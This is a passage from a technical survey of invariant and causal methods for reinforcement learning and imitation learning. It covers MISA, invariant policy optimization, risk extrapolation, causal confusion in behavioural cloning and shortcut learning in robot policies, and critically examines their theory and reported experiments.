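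Training alternates between the classifier, which learns to recognize the environment, and the shared encoder, which learns to make this harder. In the kitchens, the wallpaper helps predict the next image, so $J_D$ alone would not keep it out of $z$. But the wallpaper also identifies the kitchen, so the entropy term pushes it into the environment-specific code.

The result about identifying the causes covers only linear relations. There is no similar guarantee that this network will find the ancestors of reward. The network is trained to hide the environment's identity, which is a different condition from ICP's requirement that predictions stay the same.

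### How errors in the representation affect value

For the representation that training actually produces, Zhang and colleagues prove a bound on the error in estimated values:

$$\left|Q^\pi(x,a) - \bar Q^\pi(\phi(x),a)\right| \le \frac{J_R^\infty + \gamma L J_D^\infty}{1-\gamma}$$

$Q^\pi(x,a)$ is the true expected return from taking action $a$ after observation $x$ and then following policy $\pi$. $\bar Q^\pi$ is the same quantity according to the learned model. $J_R^\infty$ is the model's largest error in predicting the reward, over all observations and actions. $J_D^\infty$ is its largest error in predicting the next code, measured as a distance between the predicted and true distributions. $L$ limits how quickly the value can change as the code changes, and $\gamma$ is the discount factor.

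Suppose $J_R^\infty = 0.01$, $J_D^\infty = 0.02$, $L = 1$ and $\gamma = 0.99$. The bound is then $(0.01 + 0.0198)/0.01 = 2.98$. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, returns lie between 0 and 100, so the estimate is off by at most about 3% of that range. With $L = 10$, the bound rises to 20.8, which is far less useful.

Both error terms are maxima, whereas training reduces average errors on the data the agent has collected. To cover a new environment, the maxima would have to include observations from it, which the agent has never seen. Zhang and colleagues argue that the guarantee improves with the total number of samples rather than the number of environments, but more samples from the same two kitchens don't directly test the errors in a third.

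Another of their theorems bounds the average error in predicting the next code in the new environment by $\delta + 2LW_1$, where $\delta$ is the limit on the training error, $L$ now limits how quickly the dynamics change with the code, and $W_1$ is the distance between the distributions of codes in the two environments. The bound is therefore weak for an agent that reaches unfamiliar hidden states, even if its encoder completely ignores every background.

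### What the experiments found

Zhang and colleagues tested the image-based method on Cheetah Run, a DeepMind Control Suite task in which a simulated animal has to run. They trained on two environments with randomly chosen background colours and measured the error in predicting what happens next in two others. Over 10 random seeds, MISA had a lower error than both a single model trained on the pooled data and MISA trained on one environment, where it had no way to tell the background from the body. IRM started with a much higher error that fell very slowly, and they found it very brittle to tune. This makes the comparison with IRM less informative, especially as Lyle notes that IRM needs extensive tuning to be competitive.

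In the next experiment, learners had to predict an expert policy's actions from images. The expert had access to the cheetah's exact joint positions and speeds. The learners trained on two camera angles and were tested on a third, again with 10 seeds. The error on the new angle grew during training for every method, but much more slowly for MISA than for learners trained on one angle or on the pooled data.

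Only the last experiment trained a policy by reinforcement learning. The task was to swing up and balance a pole on a cart, with the state given as numbers. Zhang and colleagues added a false variable that was a multiple of one of the true ones. This multiple was 1 in one training environment, 2 in the other and 3 in the test environment. They also added noise to the true variable, which gave the agent a reason to use the cleaner false one. The observation included a number that identified the environment.

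Over 10 seeds, MISA had a much smaller generalization gap than either the same reinforcement learning algorithm trained on pooled data or that algorithm with an IRM penalty on its critic. The agent trained on pooled data failed even without the added noise. These results are good evidence that MISA can reduce reliance on a cue whose relation to the true state changes between training environments. However, in all of these experiments, the task stayed the same and the misleading variation did not affect reward, as the theory requires.

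An independent test in *Learning Domain Invariant Representations in Goal-conditioned Block MDPs* (Han, Zheng and colleagues, 2021) was less favourable. It used a simulated robot arm that had to reach goals shown as images. The agents trained in three environments with different backgrounds, table surfaces and object appearances, and were then tested in new ones. The baseline was Skew-Fit, an algorithm that learns to reach goal images without a hand-written reward. The table shows the remaining distance to the goal, averaged over 7 seeds, so lower is better.

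| Method | Reach | Door | Push | Pickup |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skew-Fit | 0.111 | 0.194 | 0.086 | 0.037 |
| MISA | 0.239 | 0.255 | 0.099 | 0.043 |
| Han and colleagues' method | 0.076 | 0.106 | 0.069 | 0.028 |

MISA did worse than plain Skew-Fit on all four tasks, even though Han and colleagues gave it the true distance to the goal as a reward. They suspect the changing goals caused this, because what counts as irrelevant depends on the goal, so MISA would have to learn a different abstraction for each one. The result therefore shows a limit on where MISA works and does not contradict the experiments with a single fixed task.

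### When matching the environments erases information

The adversarial classifier can remove information that the agent needs. Suppose that dishes are dirty 80% of the time in the blue kitchen and 20% of the time in the yellow one. The method should find a code that records only whether the dishes are dirty. But a classifier that guesses "blue" for dirty dishes and "yellow" for clean ones is right 80% of the time, so the entropy term penalizes this code.

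The best possible classifier has an entropy of about 0.50 with the correct code and 0.69, the maximum, with a code that discards the dirt. If the robot always washes, discarding the dirt also raises the squared error in predicting the reward from 0 to 0.25. Without $J_D$, the code that discards the dirt then has the lower total loss whenever $\alpha_C$ is more than about 1.3 times $\alpha_R$. Adding $J_D$ may do little to prevent this, because the environment-specific code can store the dirt instead.

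Such differences are normal in reinforcement learning because the agent's own behaviour can produce them. A robot that washes dishes reliably in one kitchen and rarely in the other will find them clean more often in the first, even if the same rules apply in both.

Research on classifiers had already exposed this problem. *On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation* (Zhao, Tachet des Combes and colleagues, 2019) gives an example with inputs spread evenly between −1 and 0 in one environment and between 1 and 2 in the other. The correct label is 1 for inputs between −0.5 and 1.5 and 0 for the rest, so a single rule classifies everything correctly. Adding 1 to every input in the first environment and subtracting 1 from every input in the second spreads both groups evenly between 0 and 1, so no classifier can tell which environment an input came from. But inputs with different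 labels now share the same value. For example, −0.25, with label 1, and 1.75, with label 0, both become 0.75. The correct labels in the two environments conflict in this way at every value, so any classifier's two error rates add up to 1.

Zhao and colleagues' learner has labels from only one environment, while MISA has rewards from all its training environments and is penalized for such mix-ups there. But matching features can still conflict with accurate prediction. *Domain Adaptation with Conditional Distribution Matching and Generalized Label Shift* (2020) gives a lower bound on the combined error, which implies that better-matched features make this error worse when label proportions differ between environments. Arjovsky and colleagues describe a related failure in which a method that matches feature distributions rejects an invariant predictor that the raw input already supports, because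 some inputs are more common in one environment than in the other.

Han and colleagues avoid the problem by collecting some of their data differently, replaying sequences of actions from one environment in the others. If transitions are nearly deterministic, this produces the same hidden states in every environment, so any remaining difference between the codes comes from appearance. Their loss pulls the codes for these matched observations together, while another term keeps codes for randomly chosen observations apart so that they don't all collapse into one. About 15% of the data has to come from replayed actions. When Han and colleagues matched codes without replaying actions, the representation mixed up different states, so the agent on the door task failed to learn well even in its training environments. The method requires repeating the same actions from the same starting point, which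 is easy in a simulator but harder with physical robots.

### Other ways to identify the relevant variables

Some recent work does not require labelled environments. *Causal Information Prioritization for Efficient Reinforcement Learning* (2025) identifies a state variable as a direct cause of reward if the two remain statistically dependent after accounting for the action and all the other state variables. This works within a single environment if the agent observes the full state and every independence in the data reflects the causal graph. A cue that perfectly tracks a cause violates the second condition. If the lamp is on exactly when the dishes are dirty, neither variable improves a prediction of reward that already uses the other, so the test identifies neither as a cause.

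The survey *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes HOMER, an algorithm that learns to decode hidden states by interacting with a single block MDP. The amount of experience it needs grows polynomially with the number of hidden states and doesn't depend on how many different images those states can produce. But decoding the hidden state doesn't discard a cue such as a lamp that tends to stay on, because the survey defines the hidden state to include everything in the current observation that helps predict the next one.

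Guarantees of this kind also depend on exploration. *Asymptotically optimal reinforcement learning in Block Markov Decision Processes* (2025) assumes that any action in any hidden state can lead to every hidden state, with probabilities that differ by at most a fixed factor. Random behaviour then covers all the observations. CoinRun does not meet this condition, since a single step can't carry the character from one end of a level to the other.

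*A Graphical Approach to State Variable Selection in Off-policy Learning* (2025) recommends against causal diagrams that show each whole state as a single point. For example, if a doctor's choice of dose depends directly on the previous dose, a state that contains only the latest test results leaves out relevant history, but a diagram of whole states can lead a researcher to misjudge whether that state is adequate. Zhang and colleagues' diagrams show individual variables instead.

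*Block Disentanglement in CRL* (2026) aims to recover a group of hidden variables together, without information from outside the group, instead of separating every variable. This could be enough for an agent, because a policy can use a code that mixes position with velocity as long as the code contains no information about the lamp. The environments may also come from interventions on unknown sets of variables, whereas Zhang and colleagues allow interventions on only one variable at a time. However, the theory assumes that every combination of values of the hidden variables can occur, which is not true of ordinary CoinRun training, where the coin's position is fixed.

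## Policies that are optimal in every training environment

Another approach leaves the agent's input alone and puts the requirement on the policy, which has to be optimal in all the training environments at once. Sonar and colleagues do this in invariant policy optimization (IPO), which adapts IRM from predictions to actions. With $R^e$ for the expected return in environment $e$, the problem is

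$$\max_{\Phi,\,\pi} \sum_e R^e(\pi \circ \Phi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \pi \in \arg\max_{\bar\pi} R^e(\bar\pi \circ \Phi) \ \text{ for every training environment } e.$$

Here $\Phi$ turns the observation into features and $\pi$ chooses an action from them. Sonar and colleagues aim to find the "causes of successful actions". Unlike Zhang and colleagues' method, IPO needs no model of the reward or of how states change, but its training environments must differ only in ways that leave the best actions unchanged, such as the colour of a key.

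### A game with one player per environment

The problem is hard to solve directly because the constraint contains a separate optimization for every environment. Sonar and colleagues use a reformulation from *Invariant Risk Minimization Games* (Ahuja, Shanmugam and colleagues, 2020). Each training environment becomes a player with its own policy $\pi^e$, but the agent always acts on the average of these policies. A player's payoff is the return of the averaged policy in that player's environment.

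The solutions are the game's Nash equilibria, where no player can gain by changing its own policy alone. Suppose two players give an action scores of 4 and 2, for an average of 3, but a score of 5 would be best in the first environment. The first player can raise its score to 8, which makes the average 5. A player can always compensate for the others in this way, so the game is at equilibrium only when the average is optimal in every environment.

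This argument requires that players can add and rescale their policies freely. Action scores allow this, and Sonar and colleagues average the scores before converting them to probabilities. For continuous actions, they average the means and standard deviations of normal distributions. A standard deviation can't be negative, so a player can't always cancel out another's contribution in this case.

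During training, the players take turns updating their policies with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard algorithm that improves a policy in small steps. While one player updates, the other policies stay fixed. Game theorists call this best-response dynamics, and it has no general guarantee of reaching an equilibrium.

In Ahuja and colleagues' image experiments, training did not settle. One task was to classify pictures of clothing whose colour predicted the training label better than their shape did. Training accuracy swung between 88%, when the averaged classifier relied heavily on colour, and 75%, when it hardly used colour. Ahuja and colleagues stopped training in the low-accuracy phase, using a threshold they had chosen by looking at the accuracy curve. On test images where colour was misleading, the classifier reached 69% accuracy, against 22% for ordinary training. Part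 of this improvement came from the stopping rule, since stopping half a cycle later would have produced a classifier that relied on colour.

### Why the representation stays fixed

IPO can update $\Phi$ from time to time, but Sonar and colleagues mostly fix it at the identity, so $\pi$ receives the raw observation. They reason that a policy on the full observation can do anything a policy on selected features can. For example, if some $\Phi$ discards colour and some $\pi$ acts well on the rest, a single larger policy can do both. They found no significant benefit from learning $\Phi$ separately.

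Such a policy exists, but it may no longer satisfy the constraint, because it now has to be the best of all policies that have access to the colour. In the regression example from the first section, predicting $Y$ from $X_1$ alone is invariant only if the representation has dropped $X_2$. Otherwise the best weight on $X_2$ is 0.909 in one environment and 0.952 in the other. Two players who respond to each other exactly would move the average back and forth between these two weights, never towards zero.

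*Linear Regression Games* (Ahuja, Shanmugam and Dhurandhar, 2020) proves that with two environments and the identity representation, this kind of regression game has an equilibrium only if the best predictors in the two environments agree. The paper adds that ordinary training on pooled data should also do well in that case. The earlier paper has a theorem supporting the identity representation, but the theorem assumes that every candidate $\Phi$ is reversible, which excludes any $\Phi$ that discards colour.

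### Linear control with distractors

The first test of IPO uses a task from *Observational Overfitting in Reinforcement Learning* (Song, Jiang and colleagues, 2019), which defines "observational overfitting" as an agent's dependence on parts of the observation that are irrelevant to the underlying dynamics. The paper's motivating example is the video game *Sonic the Hedgehog*, with the agent rewarded for moving to the right. An agent trained on 47 levels paid close attention to the timer and scoreboard, which change as the character advances. An agent that saw only the scoreboard could still reach the target training reward of 5,000. Covering the scoreboard during training raised the average test reward from 1,052 to 1,141 for one network and from 1,130 to 1,250 for another, with a standard deviation of 40 between runs.

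To study the problem in isolation, Song and colleagues keep the task fixed and build each observation from two parts. One depends on the state in the same way everywhere, and the other depends on it in a way that changes with the environment. In the linear version, the state $s$ evolves linearly, the agent pays a cost for large states and large actions, and it observes

$$o = \begin{pmatrix} W_c\, s \\ W_e\, s \end{pmatrix}.$$

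$W_c$ is the same in every environment, while $W_e$ is random. Both parts contain the whole state, so in a single environment the agent can draw its signal from the two in any proportion and still act perfectly. In a new environment, the signal it draws from $W_e$ is wrong. Song and colleagues found that the generalization gap grows roughly with the square root of the number of distractor dimensions. They could reduce the gap by overparameterizing the policy, for instance by replacing one matrix with a product of several, even though the product can't express any policy that the single matrix couldn't.

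Sonar and colleagues used a 20-dimensional state and 1,000 distractor dimensions. The table gives the average cost in new environments over 10 seeds, so lower is better. The oracle has direct access to the state.

| Method | 2 training environments | 10 training environments |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent on pooled cost | 97.7 | 68.8 |
| Overparameterized policy | 86.2 | 51.4 |
| IPO, fixed representation | 78.8 | 43.2 |
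| IPO, learned representation | 71.3 | 45.3 |
| Oracle | 32.1 | 32.1 |

IPO's advantage is much larger than the variation between seeds, which is at most 5.4 in any of these cells, but it doesn't hold at every size. With five training environments and only 100 distractor dimensions, the overparameterized policy had a cost of 36.3, compared with 42.5 and 38.5 for the two versions of IPO.

### Coloured keys and stiff doors

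The second experiment is the key-and-door task on a 5 × 5 grid. The agent trained on 48 levels, half with red keys and half with green ones, and was then tested with grey keys. IPO and PPO on pooled data both scored 0.94 in training. With grey keys, IPO scored 0.85 ± 0.03 and PPO 0.80 ± 0.12 over 10 seeds. The difference between the means is about 1.3 standard errors, so the evidence that IPO scores higher on average is weak. However, IPO's scores varied much less from seed to seed.

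The observation encodes each colour as an integer, with red as 0, green as 1 and grey as 5. Sonar and colleagues chose grey because it is furthest from the training colours. The test therefore partly measures how a network extrapolates to numbers outside its training range, since a small dependence on the colour code that is harmless between 0 and 1 can matter at 5.

In the third experiment, a simulated robot with a hook had to open doors. It was trained with hinge frictions of 0 and 0.1, then tested with frictions of 1.1 to 1.5. At 1.1, IPO opened 99.0 ± 1.3% of the doors and PPO opened 96.6 ± 2.1%. At 1.5, IPO opened 81.0 ± 12.6% and PPO opened 78.2 ± 13.7%. IPO had the higher mean at all five test frictions, but the spreads overlap at every one and there were only five seeds.

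The robots' behaviour differed more clearly than their scores. PPO learned to use the outside of the hook on three of the five seeds, to hook the handle on one, and to mix the two on the other. IPO learned to hook the handle on all five. Using the outside of the hook works when the hinge is loose but is less reliable when the hinge is stiff.

### What the constraint fails to exclude

A policy that heads for a red or green key and ignores keys of any other colour is optimal in both training environments. This policy and one that heads for any key both satisfy IPO's constraint and have the same total return, so the objective does not favour either one.

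The problem extends beyond the example with keys. Suppose that at least one policy on the full observation is optimal in every training environment. A policy then maximizes the pooled return only if it maximizes the return in each environment. With the representation fixed at the identity, the policies that satisfy IPO's constraint are therefore exactly those that maximize the pooled return, which ordinary training already aims to do. If no policy is optimal in all of them, the constraint excludes every policy.

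The control task has a 20-dimensional state, so acting correctly in ten environments imposes 200 conditions on the distractor weights for each component of the action. Because there are 1,000 such weights, infinitely many policies are optimal in all ten environments and still depend on the distractors.

The measured gain must then come from how IPO searches, which affects which of these policies it finds. Several differences could be responsible:

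- In all three experiments, IPO used half the learning rate of the baselines.
- IPO averages several policies. If they start from independent random weights, these partly cancel, so the average may depend less on the distractors from the outset.
- Each update improves the return in one environment at a time, and the next player can undo a change that helped only there.

Such explanations are plausible because Song and colleagues reduced the same gap by changing only the form of the policy. Only the last item has much to do with invariance. Training an averaged policy on the pooled return, at IPO's learning rate, would help to tell the explanations apart, but Sonar and colleagues did not include this baseline.

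### Invariant policies for one-step decisions

Requiring invariance excludes more policies when a relevant variable is hidden and a cue therefore improves the return in training. *Invariant Policy Learning* (Saengkyongam, Thams and colleagues, 2021) studies this case for contextual bandits, which are decision problems with a single step. The agent sees some features, chooses an action and receives a reward, and its action has no effect on what it sees next. Environments may differ in how the features and hidden variables arise, but not in how the reward depends on them.

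Their main example has a hidden variable $U$ and two visible features:

$$X_1 = \gamma_e U + \text{noise}, \qquad X_2 = \alpha_e + \text{noise}.$$

The reward is $\beta_1 X_2 + U$ for one action and $\beta_2 X_2 - U$ for the other, plus noise, so the first action is better when $U$ is high. If $\gamma_e = 1$ in training, $X_1$ tends to be high when $U$ is high, and the agent learns to use it. If $\gamma_e = -1$ in a new environment, the same rule picks the wrong action more often than not. If $\beta_1 = \beta_2$, and $U$ and the noise in $X_1$ are standard normal, the average reward per decision from choosing by the sign of $X_1$ is about 0.56 higher than from ignoring $X_1$ in training, and about 0.56 lower in the new environment.

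A set of features is invariant if, for a policy that uses only that set, the expected reward given those features is the same in every environment. In the example, $\{X_2\}$ is invariant and any set containing $X_1$ is not. Saengkyongam and colleagues look for the invariant set whose best policy gets the most reward. They prove that, in every environment, this policy does at least as well as always choosing the same action. Under stronger assumptions, it also has the highest worst-case reward of any policy. One of these assumptions is that for every environment there is another with the same distribution of features, but where the misleading features carry no information about $U$.

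They also prove that if nothing relevant is hidden, ordinary training on pooled data already maximizes the worst-case reward, which agrees with the argument about IPO above. Their theory assumes that every feature value can occur in every environment, so it would not cover a grey key that never appeared in training.

#### Testing for invariance in logged data

The data usually come from an earlier policy, which complicates the test. If a doctor chose doses using $X_1$, the relation between $X_2$ and the outcome can differ between hospitals simply because the doses differed. The set $\{X_2\}$ would then appear non-invariant even if it is invariant.

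Saengkyongam and colleagues correct for this by resampling the log to approximate data from a policy that uses only the features under test. They weight each record by the probability that this policy would choose the recorded action, divided by the probability under the original policy. If the new policy chooses between two doses with equal probability, a dose that the doctor gave with probability 0.8 gets a weight of 0.625, and one given with probability 0.2 gets a weight of 2.5. They then fit a single model of the reward to the resampled data and test whether its average error is the same in every environment. Under their assumptions, one such policy is enough to test each set of features.

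#### Simulations and a study of warfarin doses

In the first simulation, the learner was given the invariant set and trained policies on 10,000 samples from either two or six environments. When the policies were tested in unseen environments, the worst-case regret of the policy that used only $X_2$ stayed bounded as these environments moved away from the training ones, while that of the policy that used both features did not. This bound on regret was observed in the simulation and does not come from the theorem, which concerns worst-case reward. In a second simulation, the learner had to find the invariant set itself. As the sample size rose from 1,000 to 81,000, the test kept accepting $\{X_2\}$ and accepted the other sets less often.

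The researchers also applied the method to about 5,700 patients who took warfarin, a blood thinner whose correct dose varies widely between people. The environments were four groups of research centres that roughly matched continents. Policies trained on three groups and tested on the fourth did about equally well with and without invariance. The researchers then hid two genetic factors and added an artificial feature whose relation to them changed between groups. After this change, the invariant method did better in most test groups, but in one it failed to reject the artificial feature, perhaps because the three training groups differed too little.

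### Penalties on critics and policy losses

A penalty is easier to add to an existing algorithm than a game or a search over sets. The one that Arjovsky and colleagues use for IRM is, for each environment,

$$\left\| \nabla_{w \mid w = 1}\, L^e(w \cdot \Phi) \right\|^2$$

where $L^e$ is the average loss and $w$ a number that multiplies the output. In an actor-critic algorithm, $L^e$ can be the critic's squared error. Suppose that the critic estimates a return of 10 for some situation, but the true figure is 12 in one environment and 8 in the other. On the pooled data, no change to $w$ would help. In the first environment, however, a larger $w$ would reduce the error, and in the second a smaller one would, so both penalties are positive. A critic with this penalty was the IRM baseline in Zhang and colleagues' pole-balancing experiment. The loss can also measure how closely an agent imitates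 an expert, as in *Invariant Causal Imitation Learning for Generalizable Policies* (2023).

*Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation (REx)* (2020) penalizes differences in the losses themselves, for example by minimizing

$$\sum_e L^e + \beta\, \mathrm{Var}_e(L^e).$$

Sonar and colleagues' control experiments use the same kind of cue as Zhang and colleagues' pole-balancing experiment: clean, rescaled copies of one or two state variables, provided alongside a noisy state. Sonar and colleagues report that their method improved reinforcement learning agents in this setting.

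A predictor can have equal losses across environments without being invariant. In the regression example, predicting $Y$ from its cause $X_1$ gives a squared error of 10 in one environment and 20 in the other, because the noise differs. Using the effect $X_2$ as the prediction gives an error of exactly 1 in both, so the variance penalty favours $X_2$. *Weighted Risk Invariance* (2024) shows a similar failure in classification, where the penalty misses the invariant classifier because the causal features have different distributions in the two environments.

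Some reinforcement learning environments are harder than others. If one policy has returns of 9 and 5 in two environments and another has returns of 5 in both, the first is better in one environment and no worse in the other. But if the objective is the total return minus $\beta$ times the variance of the returns, it is higher for the second policy whenever $\beta$ is above 1.

Reducing the penalized loss may also do little to improve the policy. *Domain Generalization for Robust Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2022) applied REx to models that predict how simulated robots move, treating data from different demonstrators as different environments. The penalty improved predictions on unfamiliar data, but better predictions did not correlate well with higher returns for policies trained on those models.

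A more recent related paper, *Tackling the Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning Loss Directly* (2025), considers agents that must perform well under many possible reward functions, and penalizes the variance of return across these rewards instead of across environments. It shows that, for random rewards and linear features, this amounts to penalizing policies that concentrate their visits in a few parts of the state space. The penalty can protect an agent whose reward is not yet known, but it does not help identify which reward the designer intended.

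A separate property, invariance to the planning horizon, means that an agent takes the same action towards a distant goal as towards a waypoint on the best route there. This could let it learn on short routes and then complete long ones. An agent with this property can still pursue the wrong goal, as a CoinRun agent would if it ran past the coin to the end of a level of any length.

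## Imitating an expert without copying a misleading cue

An agent can also learn from recordings of an expert instead of from reward. The simplest method, behavioural cloning, trains a network to predict the expert's action from the observation. The network may then rely on a misleading cue just because it correlates with the expert's actions, and those actions leave many such cues in later observations.

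De Haan, Jayaraman and Levine (2019), in *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning*, give the example of a car whose dashboard has a light that comes on when the driver brakes. One network learns to drive from images of the windshield and dashboard, and another from the same images with the dashboard masked. Both predict the driver's recorded actions well, but only the second drives well on the road. The first has learned to brake when the light is on, although the light is an effect of braking.

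### Why the error appears only when the imitator drives

Suppose a recording has 1,000 frames with five stops of 20 frames each, and the light in each frame shows whether the driver was braking one frame earlier. A network that brakes exactly when the light is on misses the first frame of each stop and brakes for one frame too many at the end. It makes ten mistakes, so it is 99% accurate, and a network that has to recognize pedestrians may well score lower. But when the first network drives the car, it never brakes, because the light is off at the start and only turns on after the car has braked.

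More recordings of the expert don't reveal that the imitator relies on a misleading cue, because the expert still chooses the actions in them. The previous observation and action influence both what the imitator sees now and what the expert does now, so the two correlate. Once the imitator acts, its own actions replace the expert's, and the correlation can break. A robust imitator has to model $p(A \mid do(X))$, the expert's response if someone set the observation by hand. For example, a driver would ignore a light that someone else had switched on. De Haan and colleagues prove that, if the true causal graph accounts for every independence in the data, a model can predict these responses correctly for every observation only if it has that graph.

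Extra information can therefore make an imitator worse. De Haan and colleagues cite an experiment by Wang and colleagues on driving in a realistic video game, where one network also received the car's past positions:

| Input | Prediction error on held-out recordings (perplexity) | Distance | Interventions | Collisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With past positions | 0.834 | 144.9 | 2.94 ± 1.79 | 6.49 ± 5.72 |
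| Without past positions | 0.989 | 269.0 | 1.30 ± 0.78 | 3.38 ± 2.55 |

The spreads are wide, but the network that predicted the recordings better covered only about half the distance.

De Haan and colleagues added the expert's previous action to the observation in MountainCar (where a weak car has to climb a hill), Hopper (a simulated one-legged robot) and three Atari games. In the Atari games, the action appeared as a small number on the screen. Imitators given the previous action needed many more demonstrations to match those without it, or never matched them. In Pong, the imitator given the previous action had lower error on held-out recordings but scored worse in the game.

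### Searching for the causes of the expert's actions

Their remedy starts by training one network that can act on any subset of the variables. A candidate causal graph $G$ is a list of zeros and ones, one for each variable, and the policy is

$$\pi_G(X) = f_\phi([X \odot G,\; G]).$$

The product $X \odot G$ sets the excluded variables to zero, and the network also receives $G$ as input to identify them. Each training example uses a new random graph, so with $n$ variables the network learns $2^n$ policies at once, including one that brakes in response to the light and one that brakes in response to the pedestrian.

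To choose between them, the algorithm needs evidence from outside the recordings. If an expert is available, the algorithm collects states by running a mixture of the policies, selects those where the policies disagree most, and asks the expert what to do there. In the car example, the expert's response to a frame with a pedestrian ahead and the light off would show which policy to choose. Without an expert, the algorithm runs one candidate policy at a time and records the return for the whole episode.

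The search uses linear regression to predict each graph's score, with one weight per variable, and tries graphs with high predicted scores more often. For 30 variables, it has to estimate about 30 weights instead of testing over a billion graphs. But it may misjudge variables that are useful only in combination.

On MountainCar and Hopper, running the candidates closed most of the gap to an imitator that had never seen the previous action. The search took tens of episodes and identified the correct variables. Generative adversarial imitation learning, a rival method that matches the expert's overall behaviour, needed about 1,500 episodes to do as well on Hopper. Asking the expert also worked on both tasks and took far fewer queries than DAgger, a standard algorithm in which the expert labels states the imitator reaches. DAgger needed hundreds of queries for similar rewards on MountainCar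 and tens of thousands on Hopper.

For the Atari games, de Haan and colleagues first compressed the screen into 30 or 50 numbers. Running candidate policies then improved the score in all three games, but querying the expert was ineffective, perhaps because a policy that agrees with the expert doesn't always earn a high return. The method also works less well if each number mixes causes with cues. When they mixed MountainCar's variables this way, the reward fell from −137 to −145 with policy runs and from −140 to −165 with expert queries.

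Running an imitator can expose its reliance on the previous action, because that cue's correlation with the right action breaks as soon as the imitator takes over. But running candidate policies in ordinary CoinRun levels would not expose one that heads for the end wall, since that policy gets the coin every time.

A less demanding experiment changes only the state in which an episode starts. *Initial State Interventions for Deconfounded Imitation Learning* (2023) uses such experiments to mask misleading variables without querying the expert or observing rewards. Pfrommer, Bai and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, the method never masks a variable that influences the expert, though it may leave some misleading variables unmasked.

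### What recordings from several environments can add

Recordings from a single environment may not contain enough information for standard causal discovery to separate causes from cues. De Haan and colleagues show this for MountainCar with the previous action added as an input. The test checks whether a variable still helps predict the expert's action after accounting for the previous state and action, as a true cause should. One true cause carried 0.707 bits of information about the action on its own but only 0.019 bits after this adjustment, while the misleading variable fell from 0.654 to 0.027 bits. MountainCar's previous state and action fully determine its current state, so the current state adds almost no information, and the test would find no causes of the expert's action.

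*CIVIL* (2025) explains the ambiguity with a robot that learns to make coffee while the cup always stands next to a bowl. When inputs are correlated in this way, infinitely many linear policies can fit the demonstrations. For example, suppose the expert's action is $cx$ and the imitator sees both $x$ and $kx$, where $k$ depends on the environment. The imitator's policy is $w_1 x + w_2 kx$. With $k = 1$, every pair of weights that adds up to $c$ fits perfectly. A second environment with $k = 2$ also requires $w_1 + 2w_2 = c$, which leaves only $w_2 = 0$ and $w_1 = c$. An imitator that had learned $w_1 = w_2 = c/2$ from the first environment alone would always output zero in a new one with $k = -1$.

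*Invariant Causal Imitation Learning for Generalizable Policies* develops this idea into a method, ICIL, that needs no reward and no access to the environment. It assumes that each observation combines a state $s$, which contains the causes of the expert's action, with noise $\eta^e$ that may behave differently in each environment. The state must evolve in the same way everywhere. ICIL resembles the image-based method of Zhang, Lyle and colleagues, who also tested theirs by imitating an expert from new camera angles. It has the same shared and environment-specific encoders, environment classifier and prediction of the next observation. Instead of an error in predicting the reward, its loss has three other terms:

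- the mutual information between $s$ and the noise
- the error in predicting the expert's action from $s$
- a penalty on actions expected to lead to observations unlike those the expert encountered

The last one addresses a cloned policy's tendency to drift into unfamiliar situations. In an ablation on CartPole, removing the environment classifier hurt test performance most.

The experiments on CartPole, Acrobot and LunarLander added three rescaled copies of true variables. The training multiples were the same as in Zhang and colleagues' pole-balancing experiment, while the test multiples were between −1 and 1. The experiment on BeamRider, an Atari game, rotated the image 10 degrees left or right in training and not at all in testing, so the test fell between the two training conditions. ICIL consistently outperformed four other imitation methods over 10 runs. Adding an IRM penalty to those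 methods generally didn't help and made training less stable.

The medical test used intensive-care records to imitate doctors' decisions about ventilators. It added 20 artificial yes-or-no variables that equalled the decision with probability 0.1 or 0.2 in training and 0.8 in testing. ICIL matched 85.5% of the test decisions, compared with 79.4% for the best alternative. But the variables were usually the opposite of the decision in training and usually equal to it in testing, so a policy that relied heavily on them should have been wrong about most test patients. The alternatives were right about 77% to 79% of patients, so they probably made little use of the variables, and it is unclear why ICIL did better.

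Training on several environments helps only if the relation between the cue and the expert's action differs between them. If the brake light worked in every car, recordings from a thousand towns would not reveal that it is a misleading cue, but recordings from a car with a broken bulb might. The causes of the expert's action must also be distributed the same way in every environment. If one town has more pedestrians, the classifier can use them to recognize the town, so training pushes the encoder to discard information about them, just as the dishwashing robot's encoder could discard information about the dirt.

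ICIL also assumes that the recordings contain everything the expert acted on, but a doctor may act on a patient's pallor without writing it down. *Causal Imitation Learning with Unobserved Confounders* (Zhang, Kumor and Bareinboim, 2022) gives a test, based on a causal diagram, for whether demonstrations are enough to imitate an expert who sees more than the learner. Choosing the right inputs can be enough in such cases. In a simulation in *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning* (2026), cloning from variables chosen with a causal diagram matched the expert's performance.

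### Repeating the previous action

Experts tend to repeat their previous action, so an imitator that sees several past frames can predict the expert's next action well by inferring the last one and repeating it. *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) calls this the copycat problem. Its method assumes in advance that the previous action is the misleading cue, so it needs no search over causal graphs and trains entirely on recordings.

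A simpler remedy is to withhold information about the past. *Exposing the Copycat Problem of Imitation-based Planner* (2025) describes a driving system that hid the car's past positions in half of its training examples, so the network had to use other information. De Haan and colleagues tried a similar form of dropout, which helped on MountainCar and Hopper but did much worse than their search. It improved results on only one of the three Atari games.

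Discarding all history hurts performance when the task requires memory, and history can even help remove a false correlation. *Causal Imitation Learning under Expert-Observable and Expert-Unobservable Confounding* (2025) uses earlier parts of a trajectory to correct for hidden disturbances that affect both the observations and the expert's actions. *BPP* (2026) instead gives a robot only a few meaningful frames from its history, because long histories contain irrelevant patterns besides past actions.

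Newer policies may also have the opposite problem. *Learning Long-Context Diffusion Policies via Past-Token Prediction* (2025) reports that successive actions depend on each other much less in modern diffusion policies, which generate actions by gradually removing noise, than in the expert's behaviour. The paper therefore trains the policy to predict past actions as well as future ones. Removing information about past actions could make such a policy worse.

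### Cues in large robot policies

Much of the recent work concerns vision-language-action models, which take camera images and a written instruction and output a robot's movements. Developers train these models on very large collections of demonstrations, but the models still rely on misleading cues. In *Shortcut Learning in Generalist Robot Policies*, Xing, Luo and colleagues (2025) tested three policies trained on Open X-Embodiment, a collection of more than a million episodes. When told to put a spoon on a towel, all three consistently tried to pick up a Coke can, a task from a different part of the collection.

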